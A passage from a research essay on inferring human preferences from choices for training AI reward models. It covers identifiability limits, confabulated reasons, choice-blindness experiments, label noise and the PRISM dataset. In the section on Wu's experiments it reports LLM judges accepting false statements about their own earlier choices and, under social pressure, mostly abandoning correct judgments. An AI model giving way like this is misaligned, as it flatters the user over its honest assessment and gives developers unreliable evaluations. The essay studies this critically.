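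Adding context does not always make attribution easier. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could be as specific as "the preferred response is A". Predicting the choice from that context is trivial, so all the difficulty lies in finding the context. A useful context has to apply to many choices. Pitis and colleagues also report that a model can infer such a context, in the form of a user profile, from as few as 16 to 32 choices. Most people leave fewer than that, though collecting that many is not impractical.

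### Goals and the way people pursue them

Even with a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, an observer could not tell how that person gets from what they want to what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

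Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Consider a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is, and the reward function can then be anything. At least three explanations therefore fit everything the baker has ever done or will do:

- The baker wants good answers and is fairly good at picking them.
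- The baker wants bad answers and is so bad at getting what they want that they pick the good ones.
- The baker wants nothing, and just presses the buttons they press.

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule them out. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The explanation that the baker wants nothing is that description with a line or two added, so it is among the simplest available. The explanation that the baker wants bad answers is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, one in front of the reward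 function and one in front of the planner, so it is always about as simple as the sensible one.

These results assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's behaviour perfectly, and that the behaviour involves no chance. Those assumptions make the conclusion stronger, since no further observation could help. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly. This assumption is more questionable, because "reasonable" has no settled definition and someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation, making it the simplest by far.

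Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree a lot about what is rational, and that no one has yet found a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour. This argument is plausible but not a proof. The most worrying result doesn't depend on it, because adding or removing the two minus signs barely changes an explanation's complexity.

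*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the paper, contrasts preferences with physics, where either of two theories that always agree can be used to make predictions. An assistant that acts on the baker's supposed wishes has to know whether the baker wants good answers or bad ones, even though both theories of what the baker wants predict the same click.

Choosing among these explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. People make them all the time and mostly agree on them, which is why nobody takes the perverse baker seriously. The Bradley–Terry model includes the normative assumption that people are more likely to choose what they like better, apart from random error. This assumption rules out the perverse and indifferent bakers,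 but it also treats every regular lapse as a preference, which causes the inversion problem.

### Inferring lapses along with preferences

A researcher can also make more realistic assumptions about how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes they could quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well without showing what this person values. The paper's own model allows for two systematic departures from rational choice. People may have false beliefs, and they may give too much weight to whatever is available soon. Someone with the second tendency takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

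The examples take place on a small map of restaurants. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. Neither a simple preference for doughnuts nor one for the café explains her path, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, and she had almost reached the café. Her path makes sense if she prefers the café but gives in to temptation when doughnuts are close, and didn't foresee that she would. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

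The model includes many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, and levels of impatience and randomness. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, then uses Bayes' rule to turn those figures into probabilities for the explanations. For Alice, the result is that either she acts very randomly or she is prone to temptation. If she is prone to temptation, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the doughnut shop.

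Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the character preferred the café, then rated several explanations. They gave the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, participants saw no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Many wrote that Alice did not know about the closer doughnut shop, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each path were the same for the model and the participants, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

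In the third experiment, 50 people watched a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the participants also thought the character did. The paper calls this a majority, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, the experiment shows that many people don't simply count choices. A model that didn't account for temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as random.

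None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is a figure on a map and has no real preferences to infer, so the experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. They match because the model's builders gave it the same kind of normative assumptions that people make, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment. Their work shows that a few such assumptions can narrow the explanations from anything at all to a short list of sensible ones, each with a probability. That is a considerable improvement, and probably the most that behaviour alone will support.

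Inferring preferences from choices requires correct assumptions about how the person chooses. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A model that assumes this person is rational apart from random error gives a very high probability, by the sixth day, that they don't care about the task, since a rational person would do it at once or never. That probability never becomes high in a model that allows for procrastination. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), an analysis of methods that infer goals from behaviour, even a very mild error in the assumed link between goals and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred goals.

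A model with such errors may still predict well. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but has a couple of small errors about how the person pursues it, scores lower. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that finer details, such as what the person studies and in what order, would eventually favour the model that includes the goal. But they do not rely on this, and point out that simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models built on grammar, although linguists had good reason to expect the opposite.

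### What it takes to narrow the explanations

More data can separate correlated features if the pairs vary enough, but it can take many choices. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and one pair in 20 is of the (1, −1) kind. Only those pairs give information about the gap between the two weights. Estimating the gap to within ±0.4 with 95% confidence takes about 100 of them, and so about 2,000 choices in all. A typical PRISM participant made far fewer. A company could easily reach 2,000 choices by pooling its users, but it would then be estimating average weights, which might not match any individual user's.

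More data doesn't help when the formula has the wrong shape. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data comes from, and more data from the same part only increases certainty about the wrong line. The same problem is likely with answer length. If readers like answers to get longer up to about 400 words and then dislike further length, a linear model will give length a positive weight in a dataset of short answers and a negative weight in a dataset of long ones, and neither weight will describe the readers' preferences across all lengths.

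Another option is to add an assumption about the weights. A sparse prior, for example, favours explanations that use few features. This is reasonable, since people probably don't weigh 4,096 features when they choose an answer about bread. On the (1, 1) pairs, a sparse prior would rule out the equal split and keep (2, 0) and (0, 2), but it wouldn't favour either over the other. It would also be wrong about anyone who cared about both length and correctness.

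A better prior specifies which features are plausible. Wojtowicz and colleagues restricted their model to ten dimensions that a language model had named, such as "emotional depth" for films. This predicted people's unseen choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than ten random dimensions did. This approach requires someone to fix the subject and collect examples in advance. For responses from AI assistants, even 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between texts. Better prediction also doesn't show that the named dimensions were people's reasons, because for films, ten dimensions chosen only for capturing the most variation predicted choices about equally well.

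Researchers can also design the pairs. If they write 100 pairs in which the longer response is always the less correct one, they learn as much about the gap between the two weights as they would from 2,000 ordinary pairs. Pitis and colleagues built reversals that do something similar for context, and a controlled edit does it for a single feature. Designing pairs is the most dependable remedy for correlated features, but it has drawbacks that a larger sample does not. Someone has to decide which features to separate, and any feature nobody thought of can still vary with the rest. The pairs may also be unlike anything people normally read. If each person judges only one or two pairs, the result is still an average over people who may disagree.

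Steinhardt proposes a standard that covers most of these cases. He suggests calling a parameter good if it gives accurate predictions in a wide range of situations beyond those that produced the data, including ones where someone has intervened to change something. In his example, shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. A model may then attribute the variation in sales to chance, or to another feature that happens to coincide with warm weather. In the second case, it will predict well as long as the coincidence lasts. If the shop changes that feature and sales stay the same, the attribution was wrong.

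The standard is attractive because it turns a dispute about reasons into one about checkable predictions. For example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are no longer equivalent once the test includes a long wrong answer. The standard has to include interventions because two things can go together in nearly any setting without either causing the other, as a commenter on Steinhardt's essay noted of siblings' eye colours. Similarly, longer responses might be chosen more often in every dataset anyone has collected, only because careful writers both check their facts and write more. However, as Steinhardt acknowledges, we rarely get to observe the situations the standard refers to.

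The standard also has a limit that no number of experiments could remove. The baker who wants bad answers and always fails to get them behaves exactly like the ordinary baker in every situation, so both pass Steinhardt's test. We can tell them apart only by assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Asking the baker wouldn't replace that assumption, because the answer is also behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if we assume that people who say they want good bread usually do.

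## How far people can report their own reasons

The simplest way to find out why someone chose a response is to ask them. Most people answer readily and usually sound sensible, but they can sincerely give a reason that did not produce the choice, which psychologists call confabulation. A baker who says "I picked A because it found the cause" may be remembering how they chose, or working out, as a stranger could, why a sensible baker would pick A.

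### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence comes from a mock consumer survey described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. The researchers could only guess at the cause, which may have been a habit of looking over all the goods before choosing one.

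Another of their studies is closer to comparing two texts. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

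Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. They base these judgments on theories that they mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. By this account, someone would explain liking a stocking by its knit rather than its place on the table because the knit seems a more plausible reason.

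If this is right, outsiders who know the same theories should give the same explanations. The paper reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants judged her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such facts would affect their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

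| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and the facts' real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades count, but observers were just as accurate. On the other three judgments, participants and observers made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. By this standard, a baker who correctly says "the list made it easy to follow" has not yet shown special knowledge of their own choice.

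Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, and they don't claim that people are usually wrong. For example, someone who has just been hit by a stranger can say why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to, what they intended and how they have reacted to similar things before. In their view, people lack access only to the process that turns all this into a choice. For preference attribution, this means that the baker may not know how much the list mattered, but can probably say whether they read as far as the diagnosis.

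### Objections to the stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson raise several objections themselves. The shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish. In some of the other studies, the factor the researchers varied may have been only one of several causes, so participants who named a different cause could have been right. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions proved no better than the participants' reports. Because they asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, they could not rule out that people would report their reasons more accurately if interrupted while choosing or trained to observe their own thinking.

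Critics objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also argued that some of its statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons. That weakens the paper's best numerical evidence, so the figures in the table don't reliably measure how little people know about themselves. The critics wanted researchers to ask when people have such access, instead of whether they have it. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as valuable data when combined with other evidence, and distinguished what people say while they work on a problem from how they answer questions about it later.

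*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. It holds that introspection is about the process, so a failure to identify the causes doesn't count against introspection. One of the shoppers might accurately describe looking along the row, comparing the stockings and settling on a pair, without knowing that they chose it because of its position. The distinction is sound, but it helps introspection more than it helps attribution, because a developer who asks why someone chose a response usually wants to know the cause.

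The shoppers may also have given a true account of what they saw. If the last pair looked sheerer to them, "it was sheerer" correctly described how the stockings looked, even though it was false of the stockings themselves. Position was a cause of the choice but not a reason for it in Davidson's sense. The study therefore leaves open whether people can report what they found attractive, but it does show that they can miss an influence as simple as order and leave it out of a sincere, fluent explanation. Even if the reanalysis is right about this experiment, people's explanations still need to be compared with an outsider's guesses.

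### Explaining a choice of face that one did not make

The stocking study shows an error in the group as a whole. Position must have influenced some shoppers, but no one can say which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect the error in individuals. They later presented their method as a remedy for the 1977 paper's legacy, which Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called "mixed". Many people had cited the 1977 paper, but no programme of experiments had continued its work.

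In one study, 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

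After the researchers dropped two people who saw through the trick, 354 swaps remained, and participants noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. The total was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that something had been wrong. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson told the digest of the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards had ruled out people noticing the swaps but simply being afraid to say so.

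Participants explained choices they had not made in much the same way as their real ones. Independent raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, which is clearly confabulation. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn.

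Remembering a smile is not evidence that the smile produced the choice, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they call the reports that fit the original choice unquestionably truthful. The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows that confidence and detail are poor signs of accuracy, so a researcher can't use them to pick out the true explanations. It doesn't establish the radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues also mention, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation is the exception.

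### Swapped responses from an AI assistant

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to preference pairs. Fifty online crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. After half of their choices, they had to write a justification on a page that showed one response and stated that they had selected it as the better one. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. The workers reported the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

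Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| What the worker wrote | Trials out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the swapped-in response | 42 |
| Gave only general praise that would fit either response | 71 |

One user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the worker chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The justification page then displayed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised it for being "specific and accurate", citing its claim about brightness. Another worker praised a response for detailing what Columbus wanted to do, although only the response they had originally chosen did so. Many of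 the general justifications were about as specific as "Good response. I like it".

The 9% figure depends on a strict definition of noticing. A worker who criticized the displayed response, but did not say it was the wrong one, counted as having missed the swap. By Wu's broader count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people described it in the final questionnaire, though they had not objected to any swap. Wu argues that unspoken awareness makes no difference to developers, who store only the choice. However, it matters a great deal when judging whether people know their own preferences.

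The workers had already made their real choices when the responses were swapped, and no ordinary annotation system swaps responses afterwards, so 91% is not an error rate for preference data. The study provides better evidence about written justifications than about choices. The more worrying sign for the choices is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs. Many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between, which would have given people little reason to remember which response they picked.

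### Telling language models that they chose the other response

Developers often use LLM judges in place of human annotators, so Wu tested fifteen LLM judges on 200 pairs of responses each. For each pair, the model first picked a response and explained its choice. In one condition, the experimenter then calmly told the model that it had picked the other response and asked it to elaborate. In another, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Newer models had already replaced some of those tested when Wu published, so current judges may do better or worse.

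Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the calm misattribution, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 misattributions, but Wu describes a case in which it accepted one. It first preferred a response for steering the user toward practical steps and called the other unhelpful and repetitive. After the misattribution, it praised the other response as focused and clear. Social pressure had a much larger effect. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

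The two conditions measure different problems. A model that accepts a false statement about its earlier choice has failed to use information that is still in the conversation, whereas one that changes its answer under pressure may do so even though it has that information. So a developer could fix the first problem in a judge model without fixing the second.

Wu then removed the models' explanations and left only the bare choice. If a model could identify its own preference, this should not have mattered. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of misattributions rose from 1.5% to 52%. In the abstract, Wu describes a surge to over 50%, but that figure comes from this one model. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six stayed nearly perfect with or without the explanation.

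Wu infers that some models were matching the false statement against the text of their earlier explanations, and that others went back to the two responses. That is plausible, but neither would be introspection. A model could pass by reading the bare choice, which was still in the conversation, or by judging the pair again and reaching the same verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how carefully models read a conversation than of whether they know why they chose.

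### Wrong labels that barely change accuracy

In a third experiment, Wu tested what happens when some of the recorded choices are wrong. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the pairs, from none to half. Wu measured the strength of what each model had learned by its margin, the average amount by which it scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

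The margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy hardly changed. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance only when half of the labels were wrong, which left no information in the data about what people preferred.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose that people choose A with probability p, and that a share s of the labels is then exchanged at random. The data will show A as the chosen response with probability

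(1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

In the bread example, A had a lead of 1.5 and an 82% chance of being chosen. If 30% of the labels are wrong, A is recorded as the choice only 63% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.5. A model fitted to these data underestimates A's lead but still picks the right response, so its outcome accuracy doesn't change.

Dividing every score by three leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so a smaller margin is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful when the weakened signal lets other patterns have more influence on the scores. When 30% of the labels were exchanged, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29, while the model's accuracy on pairs dropped by less than five points. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the shift toward length.

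Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. Picking helped less as more labels were wrong, and didn't help at all when half were. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose as the number of responses grew, as happens whenever a model can choose the highest-scoring response from a larger set. Swapping the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact.

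Wu connects the experiments by arguing that a false statement about a past choice is most likely to be accepted when the pair was close. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the language models. Wu counted a model's preference as "weak" whenever it differed from the human label, but a model can have a strong preference that differs from people's.

### From a missed swap to a worthless reason

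A sceptic could argue from these experiments that, because people fail to notice when someone has swapped their choice, they must invent the justification they write. If they can invent one so easily, the argument continues, their stated reasons give no information about why they chose.

A person who misses a swap may have known exactly why they chose a response and forgotten a moment later which one it was, especially in a series of 20 similar pairs. To catch a swap, Wu's workers had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, with only one of them on the page, a false statement above it, and no "A" or "B" to check. Johansson and colleagues list forgetting among the possible explanations for their own result, along with failing to take in the faces properly and failing to compare the new face with the old. None of these is a failure of introspection, but they do suggest asking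 for reasons while both responses are still on the screen.

In Wu's data, 111 justifications came from people who missed the swap but clearly described one of the two responses. Of these, 69 (62%) described the response the person had really chosen, which does not fit the claim that the justifications were invented. Those people were using some memory of their choice even though the page contradicted it. Language models did the initial sorting and people checked it, so the exact split is uncertain. The other 42 described the response the person had not chosen. They are stronger evidence for the sceptic, but some may still be accurate descriptions. If the displayed response does contain a clear list of steps, a worker who says so has described it accurately and was misled only about having chosen it.

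Even if people invent justifications when tricked, the reasons they give in other settings may still be useful. In ordinary annotation, people explain the response they chose, so their description of its merits at least concerns the right text. A reason can also be informative without coming from introspection. The participants who judged the job applicant's intelligence knew what had influenced them, even if only from common knowledge. How accurate a stated reason is may also depend on what "reason" means. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for their choices reflected the qualities they perceived in a response more than its measurable features.

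The evidence for the sceptical argument is also thin for preference data. Wu's paper is a single-author preprint with 50 participants, who judged short responses from one dataset. Wu calculated the margin of error for missed swaps, from 86% to 94%, as if the 200 trials were independent, although each person contributed four. The effect is probably real, since it resembles the result with faces, and Wu cites experiments in which people noticed only a third to a half of the changes to their stated moral and political attitudes. But it is not known how often professional annotators would miss a swap with both responses in front of them.

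The sceptic is right that nobody should accept a justification just because it is fluent or confident. That matters when researchers score a model's explanations against annotators' written reasons. Wu's general justifications are a problem even without any trick, because "gives sufficient information" would fit most chosen responses.

Researchers could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers to measure what asking adds. They would ask people why they chose a response, and ask strangers who see the same pairs and choices to guess the reasons. If the chooser's reasons predict that person's later choices no better than the strangers' guesses do, asking has produced only common knowledge. For example, a stranger could guess that the baker liked the numbered list, but not that the baker had tried adding yeast the week before and the loaf had sunk even further.

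## Perceived qualities and the measurable features behind them

A baker who says "I picked A because it was more informative" is naming a perceived quality, inferred from visible features of the answer such as its length or its mention of a specific cause. The baker can therefore describe their impression accurately without mentioning the features that produced it.

### The lens model

Psychologists describe this kind of inference with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy of Fritz Heider's to explain how people judge properties such as size and distance. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the person can't observe the property directly and has to judge it through observable cues, as if through a lens. A cue's "ecological validity" is how closely it correlates with the true property, and its "utilization" is how closely it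 correlates with the person's judgment. The two can differ a lot, because people may rely on a nearly useless cue or ignore a good one.

In a study that Kenneth Hammond published in 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also measured how strongly each Rorschach score correlated with the estimates and with the tested IQs, which showed which scores the clinicians relied on and whether those scores were good guides to IQ.

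Suppose the length of an answer about bread has a correlation of only 0.2 with how informative it is, but 0.6 with how informative the baker thinks it is. When the baker says "A was more informative", that accurately describes the baker's impression, even if A was mostly padding.

Another baker might also call A more informative, but because it named a specific cause, not because it was longer. Both bakers give the same reason, but a developer who responds by writing longer answers will please only one of them. A single cue can also affect several impressions. The numbered list, for example, may make A seem both easy to follow and expert.

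The clinicians' estimates could be checked against an IQ test, but there is no such test for whether an answer is "helpful" or "creative". For many qualities, researchers can study only how cues relate to readers' judgments. That is enough for attribution, though it doesn't show whether the readers judged well.

### Estimating a person's weights

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes Hammond's use of the lens model as the precursor of much of the research known as policy capturing. In these studies, a researcher collects many judgments from one person about items whose cues vary, measures the cues, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgments. The researcher can then ask the person how much each cue mattered and compare the answers with the regression weights. Chen and colleagues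 summarize such studies as finding that people have real but partial insight into their own weights.

Suppose the baker rates 80 answers about bread from 0 to 100, and the best fit is

rating = 40 + 6 × (length in hundreds of words) + 3 (if there is a list) + 12 (if the diagnosis is right).

For this baker, a correct diagnosis adds as many points as 200 extra words. If response A is 150 words longer than response B, and A has a list and a correct diagnosis while B has neither, the formula puts A ahead by 9 + 3 + 12 = 24 points, 9 of them from length. If the baker says length makes no difference, they are wrong about their ratings in general, but they might still be right about this pair, because the weights are averages over all 80 answers.

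The method needs cues that vary separately and a person who judges them reasonably consistently, but people often judge identical cues differently on different occasions. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if cues work in combination, it may be impossible to assess how important any one of them is.

The regression also can't give weight to a cue that nobody measured. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such omissions matter for creative and professional work, using 317 million judgments such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared models that received only checkable features, models that also received scores on qualities described in words, and models trained on the full text. They estimated that checkable features and described qualities together account for at least 85% of shared preferences in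 coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but as little as 61% in some other fields, such as creative writing and peer review. A language model scored the described qualities, so the unexplained share may differ for qualities that human readers perceive.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of how readers judge stories, comes close to policy capturing. It trained a separate model for each reader and compared the models' weights on features of the text. The readers fell into two groups, with most general readers in one and literature students spread across both, even though the models had no information about expertise. The general readers and the students came from different datasets, so differences between the texts may explain part of the pattern.

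### The PRISM dataset

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) connects each person's choices with what that person says they want, which many preference datasets don't do. In November and December 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI model's responses be, for example, "factual and informative". They also described in their own words how an AI should behave.

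The researchers then asked participants to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. For each opening prompt, participants rated up to four answers, drawn from 21 language models, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a response good. They told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

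After each conversation, participants rated the response they had scored highest on statements such as "The response was well-written". They then rated each quality as a reason for their choice ("I chose this response because it was well-written") and wrote open feedback. Kirk and colleagues found that the reasons correlated strongly with the performance ratings but only weakly with participants' priorities in the opening survey.

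Safety was an exception to the strong correlation. On average, participants rated the chosen response 85 out of 100 for safety, but rated safety only 72 as a reason for choosing it. This makes sense if most of the competing responses were safe too.

### Features that go with higher ratings

In a working paper, Chen and colleagues used PRISM to study which features people reward and whether they are the ones people say they care about. They analyzed 29,347 responses to opening prompts, rated by 1,396 participants. They compared each response only with other responses to the same prompt from the same person, so that an easy question or a generous rater wouldn't make a feature look valuable. They also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

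The researchers measured twelve features. Seven were text proxies, each meant to represent one attribute from the survey. The proxy for "factual and informative", for example, was the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words. The other five, including length, were features the survey hadn't asked about. The table shows the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, which is a typical difference between responses to the same prompt.

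| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, at 5.56 points, although the 50-word instruction should have limited it. That is modest compared with the gap between the best and worst responses to a prompt, which was typically 52 points. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The features therefore leave out most of what made people prefer one response to another.

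The 5.56 points may not be a reward for length itself, since none of the twelve features measured whether an answer was correct.

Some of the features also related to participants' impressions as the lens model would suggest. Participants tended to think that longer responses were more factual and covered more viewpoints, and that responses with lists were more helpful. These associations were weak, at 0.07 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correspondence. The count of figures and capitalized words had almost no relation to perceived factuality (0.01), and words of caution had no detectable relation to perceived safety.

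### Three measures of the same attribute

If people know what they want, those who call an attribute important should reward it more in their ratings. Chen and colleagues tested this with three measures of each attribute. They used relative priorities, meaning how important a person said each attribute was compared with the other six, because many people rate nearly everything as important.

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Link with stated priorities |
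|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Figures and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 |
| Others' perceptions | The average factuality rating that other participants gave to responses from the same model | 0.85 |

The last column shows how much the reward for an attribute, in rating points, rises with its stated priority, averaged over the seven attributes. Zero means that priorities made no difference. People's priorities appear unrelated to their ratings when the attributes are measured by text proxies, but clearly related when the attributes are measured by other participants' perceptions.

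The difference between 0.00 and 0.85 is statistically reliable, but the figure for composites is not reliably different from either. Within the 0.85 average, the link was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and for being well written (1.43), and too weak to distinguish from zero for creativity and for reflecting the person's values.

### Stated reasons and requests for shorter answers

Stated reasons also followed people's impressions of a response much more closely than its measurable features. When someone rated a response higher than usual for an attribute, they also tended to rate that attribute higher as a reason for choosing it, with an association of about 0.55, compared with about 0.03 between a reason and the matching text proxy. In the bread example, someone who says they chose A because it was informative probably did find it informative, but a developer can learn almost nothing from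 that about A's length or how many facts it contains.

The 0.55 shows that people's reasons match their reported impressions, but not that the impressions produced the choice. Participants answered both sets of questions after the conversation, with nearly identical wording, so some of the agreement may come from answering similar questions in similar ways. They might also have adjusted their impressions to justify a choice they had already made, as in the experiments where people explained choices they had not made.

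People's open feedback was more informative about length. Chen and colleagues used written rules to identify comments asking for shorter or longer answers, and found that the people who made them weighted length differently in their other conversations. On the paper's scale, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length 6.16 fewer points than someone who never asked, enough to cancel the average reward for length of 5.56 points. This is an extrapolation, because the rules found such requests from only 7% of participants.

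The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, which rules out people just describing ratings they had already given. Oddly, the researchers detected no link between a request and the ratings in the same conversation. The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The free comments were about length and none of the sliders was, so the comparison doesn't show that free comments reveal more than sliders. A slider labelled "How long should answers be?" might have worked just as well. A developer who wants to know whether the baker likes long answers would do better to ask about length than about informativeness.

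### Stable differences that are hard to measure

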